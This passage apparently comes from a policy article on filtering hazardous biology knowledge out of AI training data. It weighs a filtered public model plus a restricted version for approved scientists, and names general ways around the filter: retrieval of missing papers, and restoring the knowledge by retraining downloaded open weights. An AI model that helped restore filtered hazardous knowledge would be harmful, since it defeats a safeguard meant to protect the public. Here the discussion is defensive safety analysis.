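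Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. In that case, the public version would either keep some hazardous knowledge or lose some of the biology knowledge that ordinary users want.

Models that can look things up are a harder problem. OpenAI says it already offers all users a plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases, literature sources and tools. A filtered public model with similar access could retrieve some of the papers missing from its training data, so the developer would still have to pay for classifiers to screen its searches and answers.

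Instead of training a second version, a developer could also connect the filtered model to a restricted database for approved scientists, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested in *Deep Ignorance*. How well this would work depends on whether a model can reason from unfamiliar papers as well as from knowledge it learned in training. If it can, scientists don't need a second version, but an attacker who obtains the same papers can use them with the public model. If it can't, the filter offers more protection, and the second version is worth paying for.

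The proposal also suits hosted models better than open ones. A developer could release the filtered version openly and keep the version for scientists on its own servers. But if the developer can restore the filtered knowledge for a tenth of the original training cost, someone with the downloaded weights and the right documents might be able to do it for a similar amount or less.
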